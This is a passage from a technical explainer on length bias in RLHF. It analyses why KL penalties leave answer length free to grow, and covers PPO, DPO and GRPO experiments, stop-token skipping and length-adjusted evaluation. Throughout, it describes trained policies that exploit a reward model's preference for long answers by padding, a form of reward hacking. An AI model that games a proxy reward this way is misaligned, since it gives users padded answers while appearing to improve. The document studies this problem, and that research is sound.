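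How much detail people want also depends on the question. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which people preferred simple explanations for simple events and wanted more complex ones only when the subject required them. The labeling guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human preferences, also define verbosity relative to what the prompt calls for. A bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question is succinct, while an answer that adds a restatement and an explanation is verbose. Two answers of the same length can therefore receive different ratings if they respond to different prompts. A reward model that adds a fixed amount for each token can't represent a length preference that varies with the prompt.

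#### Asking labelers to discount length

If labelers use length as a shortcut, better instructions might stop them. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried this at OpenAI while training models to summarize whole novels, as described in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They expected that if labelers preferred longer summaries, the models would learn to write the longest ones allowed, so they told labelers to judge each summary relative to its length. When comparing a 100-token summary with a 200-token one, labelers were to imagine that the writers had budgets of 100 and 200 tokens, and to decide which summary made better use of its budget. Labelers were also told to penalize minor details that took up space.

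With these instructions, Wu and colleagues found that length had an insignificant effect on judged quality, and the summaries did not often reach the limits of 128 to 384 tokens. In the earlier Reddit project, length had been a significant confounder. The two projects shared many labelers, so differences between the labelers probably don't explain the change. But the projects also differed in other ways, such as the texts and the amount of compression, and nobody ran the book project without the instruction. The labelers also had extensive training and regular feedback, and an anonymous crowd might follow the rule less faithfully.

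A labeler who follows the instruction judges each summary against its own length budget, so the labels don't reward padding. But the labels also don't show which budget was right or reward stopping at a sensible length, so the developers have to set that length themselves.

### Length bias in current reward models

Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove length bias, with mixed results. *Reward Bias Substitution* concludes that reward has correlated with length, independent of content, from the earliest reward models for language to the present. *One Bias After Another* finds that the bias now favors longer responses in some cases and shorter ones in others.

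That study tested five reward models on grade-school math problems, where an answer's length doesn't determine whether it is correct. Each problem came with a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer of similar length (184 words), and a padded correct answer (477 words). A reward model with no length bias would score the concise and padded correct answers above the incorrect one equally often. The oldest of the five, built on the language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but often scored it higher when it was padded, so it was responding to length instead of correctness. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored the concise incorrect answer above the padded correct one, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for verbosity.

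On RewardBench 2, a benchmark with a much wider range of prompts, the rank correlation between reward and length was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and 0.27 for a leading Skywork model, so the Skywork model still tended to score longer answers higher. These figures pool answers to different prompts, and some prompts call for longer answers. When the researchers compared 64 answers to the same prompt, the average absolute correlation across the five models was only 0.10. That is far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found in 2023, although the two studies used different prompts and different models to write the answers.

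A correlation this low is compatible with the doubling in length that Li and colleagues saw, because samples from a single model cover a limited range of lengths, and training can take the policy well outside that range.

### The harmlessness exception

If length growth comes mainly from the reward model, a reward model that doesn't favor long answers shouldn't cause it. The harmlessness run by Singhal and colleagues is consistent with this. Its reward model, trained on Anthropic's comparisons, gave scores that correlated with length at about −0.3, and answers did not get longer.

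The result is from a single experiment, but it shows that PPO doesn't make answers longer under every reward. The harmlessness comparisons were also hard to learn, and the reward model ranked only 68% of held-out pairs correctly, between the figures for WebGPT and Stack. Difficult data therefore doesn't always produce a preference for length. The labels probably have to favor longer answers, or some feature that longer answers usually have.

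This may also affect the HH averages, since that dataset combines helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. If shorter answers tend to win the harmlessness comparisons, the gap of about four tokens understates how much people favored longer answers when judging helpfulness.

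## Why does a KL penalty leave length open?

A reward model that scores long answers higher trains the policy to write more. For many prompts, the KL penalty does little to prevent this. It penalizes text that the reference model would be unlikely to write, but the reference model already writes answers of different lengths to the same prompt. The policy can therefore write the longer ones more often without producing anything unusual for the reference model.

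How much KL penalty a longer response incurs depends on the numbers involved. The worked examples below illustrate this with simple assumptions, not published measurements. Several theoretical papers support the reasoning, and some correct parts of it.

### Separating length from text

The text of an answer determines its length, so the chain rule for KL divergence splits the total into a length term and a text term:

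KL(policy ‖ reference) = KL(lengths) + average KL(text, given its length)

The length term compares how often the policy and the reference model write answers of each length. The text term compares what they write at a given length, averaged over the policy's answers. If the policy writes 200-token answers more often, but chooses among them exactly as the reference model would, the text term is zero and only the length term remains.

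The text term does heavily penalize crude padding, such as repeating one sentence. Singhal and colleagues suspected this effect in their length-only runs.

The size of the length term depends on how much the reference model's answers to a prompt vary in length. Suppose the logarithm of length has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the policy doubles the typical length while keeping the same spread. The cost is

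(ln 2)² / (2 × 0.6²) = 0.48 / 0.72 = 0.67 nats

Measured spreads vary widely around that assumption. In *CASTILLO*, Perez-Ramirez, Kostic and Boman (2025) sampled 10 answers to each prompt from 13 open models. The standard deviation of length averaged between 7% and 45% of the mean, depending on the model and the set of prompts. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) reports an average of 109%, based on 100 answers to each of 1,000 chatbot prompts. Ten answers will often miss the rare, very long ones, which may explain part of the gap. The table converts these spreads into the KL divergence needed to double length, again assuming that log length is normally distributed.

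| Standard deviation as a share of mean length | Standard deviation of log length | Cost of doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (lowest in *CASTILLO*) | 0.07 | 49 nats |
| 25% | 0.25 | 4.0 nats |
| 45% (highest in *CASTILLO*) | 0.43 | 1.3 nats |
| 66% (the example above) | 0.60 | 0.67 nats |
| 109% (chatbot prompts) | 0.88 | 0.31 nats |

The penalty therefore constrains length well on prompts where the reference model's answers are all about equally long, but hardly at all where their lengths vary a lot.

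The normal assumption is only rough. In the chatbot data, it passed a standard test of fit for 60.3% of prompts, while a heavier-tailed distribution passed for 93.1%. With a heavier tail, the same increase in average length requires even less KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reference distribution is heavy-tailed, the average can rise without limit with almost no KL divergence. In practice, the maximum answer length limits the average.

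### Skipping a stop token

A language model ends its answer by producing a special stop token. *Cliff* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, points out that the probability of this token at each position controls the length of the model's answers. Changing that probability at just one position can therefore be enough to lengthen an answer.

Suppose the reference model stops half the time at the end of the first paragraph, and the policy never stops there. Every continuation is then twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model, which adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL divergence. The policy can then write exactly what the reference model would have written if it had continued. The log ratio for each of those tokens is zero, so the KL divergence is the same whether the new paragraph has 20 tokens or 200.

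If the reference model stops at a given point in a response with probability s, never stopping there adds −ln(1 − s) nats to the policy's KL divergence. That is 2.3 nats when s is 0.9 and 4.6 nats when s is 0.99. The penalty therefore restrains length more when the reference model is nearly certain to stop, as it might be after a one-word answer to a factual question. But many answers have several places where stopping and continuing are both plausible, and skipping three stops that are each 50% likely adds only 2.1 nats.

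Changing the wording throughout an answer can add much more to the penalty. An average log ratio of 0.05 per token, which is barely noticeable at any one token, adds up to 5 nats over 100 tokens. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) makes a similar argument about training in which a model earns reward for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Every token that departs from the reference model adds to the penalty, so the model can earn the reward with the smallest penalty by changing the few tokens of the final answer and leaving the reasoning alone. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) observe more generally in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that very small, well-targeted changes could substantially alter a policy's behavior while keeping the KL divergence small.

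*Cliff* also derives when GRPO pushes a policy to keep writing where it could stop. GRPO applies an answer's standardized score to each of its tokens, so it makes every non-stop token in a high-scoring answer more likely, and a long answer has more of these tokens. Across a group of answers, the net push toward length is the sum of each answer's standardized score times its length. This sum is positive when longer answers tend to score higher.

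The paper considers rewards for correct answers, where this push is harmless because longer answers get higher rewards on average only if they are correct more often. It concludes that GRPO amplifies any correlation between length and correctness in the policy's own answers, and that length hacking does not occur. With a learned reward that favors length, the same formula pushes toward longer answers whether or not they are better. The formula covers only the push from the reward, not the KL penalty that has to offset it.

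### Choosing the longest of eight answers

Best-of-n sampling is a real example of how much length can grow within a small KL budget. Stiennon and colleagues gave its divergence as ln n − (n − 1)/n, but this formula is an upper bound. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it is not always exact, using a model with only two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n's divergence from that model can never exceed ln 2, however large n is, while the formula keeps growing. They also show that the formula is nearly exact when no single answer is likely. For n = 8, the error is at most 0.011 nats if every answer has a probability below 1 in 10,000. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same upper bound differently.

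The KL divergence of best-of-8 is therefore at most ln 8 − 7/8, or about 1.2 nats, whatever the selection rule. If the rule keeps the longest answer and breaks ties at random, the choice depends only on length, so the text term is zero. In the longest-of-8 comparison by Singhal and colleagues, this rule added 41 tokens (41%) to the average answer on WebGPT, 46 (23%) on Stack and 58 (98%) on RLCD.

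With their coefficient of 0.04, the KL penalty for a policy that behaved this way would be at most 0.05 reward units. The WebGPT policy added 130 tokens and gained 0.82 units, almost all of which came from length. If the reward rose evenly with length, the first 41 of those tokens would add about 0.25 units, five times the maximum penalty.

If log length is normal, these increases imply that its standard deviation across the SFT models' answers was about 0.26 on WebGPT and 0.55 on RLCD. The 256-token limit makes the Stack figure hard to use. Reweighting the SFT answers by length alone to reach the trained policies' average lengths would then produce a KL divergence of about 5.3 nats on WebGPT and 0.4 on RLCD, or penalties of 0.21 and 0.015 reward units. The WebGPT penalty is about a quarter of the total reward gain, so it mattered, but it was far too small to outweigh the reward from the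 extra length. The RLCD penalty was negligible.

The penalty did influence these runs. Singhal and colleagues report that the KL divergence usually fell in the second half of training. They attribute this to the penalty pulling the policy back toward the SFT model after the policy had learned to score well.

### How the gain divides between length and everything else

Answers can grow despite the penalty because making them longer adds little KL divergence. That alone doesn't determine what share of the reward gain comes from length, or whether a stronger penalty would reduce that share. A model with two features gives a simple answer.

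Suppose each answer has a length and a quality, measured as distances from the reference model's average. Under the reference model they are independent and normal, with standard deviations σ_L and σ_Q. The reward is linear:

reward = a_L × length + a_Q × quality

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(reward / beta). Multiplying a normal distribution by an exponential of this kind moves its mean and leaves its spread unchanged. For feature i, which is either length or quality,

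- the mean shifts by a_i σ_i² / beta
- the reward gain is a_i times the shift, or a_i² σ_i² / beta
- the KL cost is a_i² σ_i² / (2 beta²)

Both gains contain the factor 1/beta, so each gain's share of the total does not depend on beta. In the table below, one standard deviation of length adds 0.2 reward units and one of quality adds 0.1.

| Beta | Length growth, in standard deviations | Gain from length | Gain from quality | Total KL | Length share |
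|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 2.5 nats | 80% |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.63 nats | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.16 nats | 80% |

Quadrupling beta cuts length growth by three quarters but doesn't change the length share. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, while the reward and the reference model together determine the direction it moves in.

#### Theoretical support

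*Reward Bias Substitution* contains the mathematical basis for this result, although it uses the model for a different purpose and does not present it as a realistic picture of RLHF. It also covers correlated features, where length can grow even if the reward gives it no weight. For example, if the reward increases with detail, and detailed answers from the reference model tend to be long, the best policy writes longer answers too.

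The length share is still easy to calculate when features are correlated, provided that length and reward are jointly normal across the reference model's answers. Let V be the variance of the reward and ρ its correlation with length. The total gain is V / beta. Among answers of the same length, the reward has variance (1 − ρ²)V, so the gain there is (1 − ρ²)V / beta. The remaining ρ²V / beta comes from length, so the length share is ρ².

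A more general result applies without any normal distributions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study why models come to agree with users' false beliefs, but their main theorem covers any bounded feature of an answer, including length under a token limit. In the notation used here, the best policy changes the feature's average by

covariance(feature, exp(reward / beta)) / Z

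where the covariance is taken over the reference model's answers and Z is the usual normalizing constant. The earlier example with concise and padded answers provides a check. At beta = 1, the covariance between being padded and exp(reward) is 0.98 and Z is 4.12, so the padded share rises by 0.24, from 30% to 54%.

When the penalty is strong, the change in a feature's average is approximately the covariance between the feature and the reward, divided by beta. Average length therefore rises if the reference model's longer answers tend to score higher. For features that are either present or absent, the change also scales with how much the reference model varies, so it is small if the model almost never or almost always shows the feature. Best-of-n has a similar formula, with a power of the answer's reward rank in place of the exponential.

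Gao and colleagues reach the same kind of division by assuming instead that a score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high score then raises both quality and noise in proportion to their variances. They also found that the optimized scores rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, as in the two-feature model. But this kind of model predicts that true quality always rises with the score, and in their experiments quality eventually fell. This kind of model can at best describe training before the reward model starts to fail more badly.

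### Comparing the prediction with three datasets

Singhal and colleagues measured both quantities needed for a test. Squaring their average correlations between length and reward (0.72, 0.55 and 0.67) gives the predicted length shares.

| Dataset | Predicted length share | Observed length share |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 52% | 98% |
| Stack | 30% | 47% |
| RLCD | 45% | 73% |

The predictions put the three datasets in the right order, though a random ordering would be right one time in six. The predictions are all too low. When the coefficient was three times as high, the observed shares were 85%, 44% and 81%, in the same order and still above the predictions.

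Given how much each policy gained from length, the model predicts how much it should have gained from everything else. The policies achieved about 2% of this predicted gain on WebGPT, 50% on Stack and 30% on RLCD.

One likely reason is that response lengths are skewed. The exponential in the optimal policy gives the most weight to extreme values, and lengths have more extreme high values than a normal distribution does. In *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions*, the longest 10% of answers to a prompt contained 35.7% of all the tokens on average.

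Suppose length follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, while quality remains normal. If each accounts for half the variance in reward, the predicted length share is 50%. The actual share is 56% when average length has grown by 25%, and 67% when it has doubled. With skewed lengths, a stronger penalty should therefore reduce the length share somewhat, as well as the amount of growth. The claim that beta doesn't affect the share is exact only in the normal case. The effect was probably smaller in the actual runs, because token limits cut off the longest answers.

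The formulas also describe the best possible policy, which training may not reach. Shapira and colleagues note that PPO should approximate it only near convergence and with a flexible enough model. A policy can raise its reward on most prompts by stopping less often, whereas improving the content requires something different for each question. It could plausibly learn to stop less often first and learn the rest slowly or never. Ending the runs too early is a less likely explanation, since Singhal and colleagues tried up to 400 steps, at least twice the usual number, and generally saw no further improvement in reward. But a policy can stop improving before it reaches the optimum, and they trained only a small set of added weights.

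Part of the reward may also be impossible to learn. If a reward model's scores depend on accidents of wording, they vary between answers in ways that no general strategy can exploit. This variation lowers the scores' correlation with length but adds nothing to the gain from other features, so the predicted length share is too low.

The two columns measure slightly different things. The correlations compare answers to the same prompt, whereas the length buckets mix answers to different prompts and, on WebGPT, contain few answers from both models. The prediction would also be somewhat higher if each prompt's correlation were squared before averaging, rather than after. These differences could explain some of the gap between 52% and 98%, but probably not all of it.

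### Adding up or averaging the penalty

The mathematics above defines the KL divergence over whole answers, while training code calculates it from individual tokens. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes both views. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) explains that the divergence for a whole answer is the expected sum of the per-token terms. Some code averages over tokens instead, which changes the penalty on long answers.

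Because the KL penalty is summed over tokens, a longer answer can accumulate a larger penalty. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), which penalizes distance from a teacher model, notes that a summed penalty is in effect multiplied by the answer's length and can favor short outputs. The sum restrains length only to the extent that the policy's text has drifted from the reference model, so extra tokens that the reference model would have written anyway add no penalty. If each token drifts by 0.02 nats on average, 130 extra tokens add 2.6 nats, which lowers the reward by about 0.1 at a coefficient of 0.04.

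Averaging the log ratio over tokens removes this restraint. *Distill Where the Student Goes* recommends averaging because it makes the coefficient easier to tune, but it can also let the policy reduce its penalty by padding. Suppose a 100-token answer has a total log ratio of 5 nats, or 0.05 per token. Now suppose the policy skips the stop at the end, which adds 0.69 nats, and continues for 100 tokens that are equally likely under the policy and the reference model. These tokens add nothing to the total, so it rises only to 5.69 nats, and the average falls 43%, to 0.028. If the code subtracts this average from the reward, the longer answer gets a smaller penalty.

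Whether the penalty is part of the reward or the loss also matters. Shah and colleagues show that the penalty's correct gradient has two parts. The first pulls each token's probabilities toward the reference model's. The second makes a token less likely if the answer containing it has a high total penalty. Subtracting the log ratio from the reward, as in PPO, gives the correct gradient on average. With a KL estimate in the loss, as in GRPO, automatic differentiation leaves out the second part, so a decision to continue past a possible stop is not penalized for any drift in the text that follows.

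GRPO's estimate also tends to understate the penalty for a skipped stop. For each token, it computes r − 1 − ln r, where r is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. If the reference model stops half the time and the policy never does, r is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.19 nats instead of 0.69. Rare samples with very large values normally make up the difference. If the policy still stopped once in a thousand times, the estimate for that one sample would be about 493 nats, which would bring the average close to the true value. A policy that never stops at that point never produces such a sample, so the average stays at 0.19 nats.

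One common version of the KL penalty does not pull the policy toward the reference model. It puts the plain log ratio in the loss, which gives a gradient that averages zero, so the penalty only adds noise. In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on math problems, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found that this version needed the most KL divergence to reach a given reward, whatever the coefficient. Two runs with the same coefficient may therefore restrain length to very different degrees, depending on which version they use.

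## What happens to length when the KL penalty is tightened or relaxed?

Differences in code make KL coefficients from separate papers hard to compare, but several groups have varied the penalty within a single setup. In most of their experiments, a stronger penalty led to shorter answers. The share of the improvement that came from length changed less predictably and sometimes rose.

### Tripling the coefficient in PPO

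Singhal and colleagues repeated their PPO runs with the KL coefficient raised from 0.04 to 0.12, which was about the highest value that did not hinder convergence in their setup. The table shows average lengths in tokens and the part of the reward gain that length does not explain.

| Dataset | SFT length | Length at 0.04 | Length at 0.12 | Non-length part at 0.04 | Non-length part at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
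| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 120 | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 250 | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 97 | 27.2% | 19.1% |

On WebGPT, the stronger penalty cut length growth by 85%, from 130 tokens to 20. On Stack it cut growth only from 54 tokens to 47, and on RLCD the answers became slightly longer. After PPO, the Stack policies tend not to stop on their own, so the 256-token limit probably hides part of the penalty's effect there. The limit can't explain the RLCD result, where answers averaged fewer than 100 tokens.

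WebGPT and RLCD probably differ because the standard policy's length growth adds much more KL divergence on WebGPT (5.3 nats, by the earlier estimates) than on RLCD (0.4 nats). At a coefficient of 0.12, the resulting penalty on WebGPT is 0.64 reward units, more than three quarters of the standard policy's reward gain there. On RLCD the penalty is 0.05 units, compared with a gain of 0.94, so tripling it creates little incentive for shorter responses.

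On WebGPT, the non-length share of the reward gain rose from 2.0% to 15.1% under the stronger penalty, mainly because the total gain fell from 0.82 to 0.20. The non-length gain itself rose only from 0.02 to 0.03 reward units, so the higher percentage doesn't show that the policy learned much more about quality. Average rewards elsewhere in the paper imply a total gain of 0.39 for the stronger penalty, which would put the non-length share at about 8%.

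On RLCD, the stronger penalty reduced the non-length gain by more than half, from 0.25 to about 0.12, but reduced the gain from length by less than a third, from 0.69 to 0.49. The penalty seems to have limited whatever else the policy was learning more than it limited length. These are probably single runs, though, so a shift of a few percentage points in length's share of the gain may be chance.

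Singhal and colleagues conclude that length's share of the gain stays consistent when PPO changes. This holds loosely, since length accounts for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD at both coefficients and for a bit less than half on Stack. It also agrees with the simple model of two normally distributed features, in which beta does not affect the length share. But that model predicts that tripling beta will cut length growth by two thirds, and none of the three datasets showed a reduction close to that size.

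The simulated annotators also preferred the standard policy's answers to those from the high-penalty policy, which won 45% of comparisons on WebGPT and Stack and 43% on RLCD. The SFT models, before RL training, won 42%, 42% and 37% against the standard policy. By this measure, the stronger penalty eliminated roughly half or more of the improvement from RL training. A preference for long answers could explain this on WebGPT, but is unlikely to on the other two datasets, where the two policies' answers were about equally long.

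### Removing the penalty from a length-only reward

Singhal and colleagues also removed the penalty in their experiment with a reward that measures only length. With this reward, all of the gain comes from length at any coefficient, so the penalty can affect only how much longer the answers get and what the added text contains. The table gives average lengths in tokens, with win rates against the SFT model in brackets.

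| Dataset | SFT length | Target length | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 156 | 118 (56%) | 167 (53%) |
| Stack | 203 | 250 | 252 (59%) | 248 (58%) |
| RLCD | 59 | 120 | 98 (64%) | 163 (51%) |

Removing the KL penalty increased length growth from 18 to 67 tokens on WebGPT and from 39 to 104 on RLCD. But the longer answers won less often, and on these two datasets they no longer beat the SFT model by a significant margin. On Stack, removing the penalty made almost no difference.

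These results fit the researchers' hypothesis that the penalty blocks crude padding and pushes the policy toward more descriptive answers. The 13-point drop on RLCD is too large to be chance, but the 3-point drop on WebGPT could easily be noise.

A simpler possible cause of the lower win rate on RLCD is that the policy trained without the penalty never learned to end its answers. Training cut them off at 156 tokens, but the evaluation allowed 256, and the policy overshot its target by 43 tokens. An answer of 163 tokens earns a reward of 0.64, while one of 98 tokens earns 0.82, so the unpenalized policy probably did worse even on the reward it was trained to maximize.

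If the hypothesis is right, the KL penalty affects the kind of length growth as well as the amount. The remaining growth is fluent text that resembles a good long answer, so readers and judges have more trouble recognizing it as padding.

### Varying beta in DPO

DPO does not measure the KL divergence during training. Its loss defines a response's implicit reward as beta times the log ratio of the response's probabilities under the policy and the reference model. With a smaller beta, the policy has to move further from the reference model to express the same difference in reward. Changing beta in DPO also changes the reward itself, because a single network serves as both policy and reward model. The PPO experiments used the same reward model at both coefficients.

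Park and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH and on the Reddit summaries, with betas of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. On both datasets, smaller betas gave longer answers on average, so beta restrains length growth in DPO.

But KL divergence was a poor guide to length, because a policy could move far from the reference model without writing longer answers. The researchers also trained models with a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every token. With this penalty, models trained at low betas wrote answers about as long as those from ordinary DPO at a beta of 0.5. Their KL divergence was significantly higher, and so were their win rates, by close to 20% on HH and 15% on the summaries.

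Length also grows very early in training. Park and colleagues followed one ordinary DPO run on HH, with a beta of 0.1, for two passes through the data. Within the first tenth of the first pass, the model's answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's, and its win rate had reached its peak. Length and KL divergence kept rising after that, but the win rate did not.

In a matching run with the length penalty, answers barely grew and the win rate improved throughout. The final model had a higher win rate than the ordinary DPO model, with less than 40% of its KL divergence and answers about half as long. The researchers suggest that ordinary DPO quickly exploits the judge's bias toward long answers and then fails to learn subtler features. The judge, GPT-4, is known to favor long answers, so the shorter model's advantage is probably real, though there was only one run of each kind.

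Rafailov and colleagues saw a similar early peak on the Reddit summaries, where models with a loose KL penalty did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The length penalty helped less in their experiments. At low KL divergence, length-penalized models had lower win rates than ordinary DPO models, and at higher divergence their quality still declined. The benefit on HH may therefore not carry over to other datasets.

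### Does a tight KL budget favor length?

Park and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in DPO's implicit reward could be explained by response length. Length explained little or none of it on the training answers, but 30% to 46% on the policy's own answers. They interpret this as an out-of-distribution failure, in which the reward develops a length bias on the longer answers that the policy writes.

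Rafailov and colleagues extended this analysis to Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained on the Reddit summaries with seven values of beta. For each model size and checkpoint, they regressed the log ratio on length, using the policy's own answers. Length explained more of the variation in the log ratio for weaker models than for stronger ones, and at every model size it explained more when the KL budget was smaller.

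One hypothesis is that a model relies on simple features when its capacity is limited, either because the network is small or because it has to stay near its reference model. Length is simple and common in preference data, so either limit would lead the model to depend on it more. If so, a tighter penalty should raise the length share even while it reduces length growth. The PPO results on RLCD fit this prediction, but those on WebGPT show the opposite.

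#### Other explanations for the pattern

A regression of this kind can show a relationship with length even if the policy has learned nothing about length. The log ratio of an answer is a sum over its tokens. On the policy's own answers, the expected log ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so the total tends to rise with length.

Suppose a policy's answers average 100 tokens with a standard deviation of 50. Suppose the log ratio averages 0.05 nats per token and varies independently across tokens with a standard deviation of 0.3. The variance in an answer's total log ratio is then 0.05² × 50² = 6.25 from length plus 100 × 0.3² = 9 from the tokens. Length explains 6.25 / 15.25 = 41% of this variance, well within the range that Park and colleagues measured.

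This could also explain the contrast with the training data. Other writers produced those answers, so their log ratios can average zero or less per token and need not build up with length.

The same arithmetic can account for the effect of model size. At a given beta, the 1-billion-parameter model reached a much higher KL divergence than the larger ones, and more drift per token strengthens the relationship with length. But it gives the wrong prediction for the KL budget. If the average drift and its variance are both half as large, length explains only 26% of the variation, whereas Rafailov and colleagues found that it explained more under tight budgets.

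Their limited-capacity hypothesis is one possible explanation, and the timing of learning is another. Some of the checkpoints with low KL divergence may come from early in training. If a policy learns to write longer answers before it learns anything else, length will dominate at these checkpoints whether or not a penalty constrains the policy.

A third possibility is that policies with looser budgets write answers of more uniform length. The regression measures differences among a policy's answers, not the change from the reference model. If a policy's answers were all about twice as long as the reference model's and nearly equal in length, length growth could be the policy's main change and still explain little of the variation among its answers.

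#### Extrapolation under a loose penalty

A loose penalty can also lead DPO to overestimate the value of unfinished answers, according to Rafailov and colleagues. They interpret DPO as learning a value for each unfinished answer, which depends on the values of all possible next tokens. Many of those continuations never appear in the training data, so their values are guesses. When the penalty is loose (low beta), the value of the unfinished answer approaches that of the highest-valued next token, whose value the model has often overestimated.

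This is compatible with length playing a larger role under tight KL budgets. A loose penalty may allow more extrapolation of every kind, including length growth, while a tight one allows less extrapolation overall but a larger share of it is in length.

### The early-stopping result

In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had much the same effect on quality as stopping training early. In place of human judges, they used a large reward model, the gold model, to label pairs of answers. They trained a smaller reward model on those labels, then used PPO to train the policy against the smaller model. Scoring the policy's answers with the gold model let them measure quality by the same standard that had produced the labels.

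"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared policies trained with several KL penalty coefficients and found that the gold reward model's score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, not on the coefficient. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, with about the same gold score as an unpenalized run at that divergence. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the score from the smaller proxy reward model used for training but did not measurably raise the gold score, so it widened the gap between apparent and actual quality. The paper's other experiments set the penalty to zero, but it cautions that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings.

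They did not measure length in these runs, although in other experiments with the same setup they had seen policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better. If the early-stopping result also applies to length, a stronger penalty has the same effect on length as stopping training earlier. On HH, length nearly doubled within the first tenth of the first pass, so stopping earlier would reduce length growth but not necessarily the length share.

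The RLCD runs look much like this. With the stronger penalty, the policy had already reached the standard policy's length but had improved less in other ways. In the WebGPT runs, however, the stronger penalty removed most of the length growth.

#### Later evidence

Recent work partly supports this picture but does not settle it. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced ε-DPO, which adjusts beta for each preference pair based on an estimate of whether a slightly higher or lower value would help the policy separate the preferred answer from the rejected one. They compared it with TR-DPO, which loosens the penalty by regularly moving the reference model toward the current policy.

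On HH, TR-DPO could not match the win rate of ε-DPO at the same KL divergence. So the way a method relaxes the penalty matters, as well as how far the policy moves. This only partly conflicts with the 2022 result, which concerned different coefficients within one method. Gao and colleagues had themselves warned against using KL divergence to compare methods, because PPO reaches a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

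The benchmark results in the same paper suggest that length also depends on how the penalty is relaxed. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, standard DPO had a raw win rate of 37.9% on AlpacaEval and a length-controlled win rate of 40.3%. The two versions of TR-DPO raised the raw rate by about 9 points but the length-controlled rate by only about 3, which is consistent with longer answers. ε-DPO raised the two rates by similar amounts, 7.0 and 6.1 points. The comparison is indirect, because Lee and colleagues took the DPO and TR-DPO figures from other papers.

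Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how large a KL budget is worth using. In their theory, the achievable improvement grows with the square root of the budget until the budget reaches roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Beyond that, a larger budget mostly gives the policy more opportunities to exploit the reward model's errors. In their experiments, they used best-of-n and also reweighted 8,192 sampled answers per prompt by the formula for the best policy. Neither method trains a policy, so the experiments can't test whether a KL penalty acts like early stopping.

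Their result helps explain why a KL budget large enough to make good use of the preference data is usually also large enough for considerable length growth. With 300,000 comparisons, the useful budget is at most about 12.6 nats, and less if few of the comparisons are relevant to a given prompt. Doubling the length of an answer often takes 4 nats or less.

### What the penalty can and cannot control

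A large enough KL coefficient would hold the policy at the reference model and stop length growth, along with every other change. At the coefficients people use, answers still get longer. A stronger penalty can reduce this growth, but it also reduces the reward gain, and the size of both effects varies widely. On WebGPT, tripling the coefficient removed 85% of the length growth and between 44% and 76% of the reward gain, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. On RLCD, the same change removed between 27% and 35% of the reward gain without making the answers shorter.

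A stronger penalty is even less reliable for reducing the length share. That share fell on WebGPT, hardly changed on Stack and rose on RLCD, and the DPO regressions suggest that models depend more on length under tight KL budgets. A developer who raises beta may get shorter answers, but can't assume that more of the remaining improvement will come from quality.

Answers can also stay short without a reference model. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, compared DPO with SimPO, a related method whose loss uses the policy's average log probability per token and no reference model. They searched over many settings for each method with Phi-3 Medium. The best DPO run averaged 120 tokens per answer, with a KL divergence of 55 from the SFT model. The best SimPO run's answers were 23% shorter, its KL divergence was 21% lower, and its average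 reward was slightly higher.

A version of DPO that keeps the reference model but divides each log ratio by the answer's length also did better than ordinary DPO, with answers 16% shorter and KL divergence 26% lower. The length advantage shrank when Ahrabian and colleagues included less successful settings. They also warn that a policy trained without a reference model can drift far from where it started. But in their best runs, changing how the loss treats length reduced both length and KL divergence without lowering the reward. The stronger penalty in PPO did not achieve this on any of the three datasets.

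## How much improvement remains when length is held equal?

Even if most of a policy's reward gain comes from length, people might still prefer its answers at equal length. Researchers usually check this by fitting a regression that uses each answer's source and length to predict which answer people prefer, then calculating the prediction for answers of equal length. In the best-documented early case, about two thirds of the improvement from human feedback remained after this adjustment. The method can overestimate or underestimate the remaining improvement.

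### The first adjusted result

Stiennon and colleagues already suspected in 2020 that length explained part of their success, because their policies had learned to write longer summaries. They fitted a logistic regression to the labelers' choices between a policy's summary and the human-written reference:

log-odds(policy's summary wins) = a + b × ln(policy's length / reference length)

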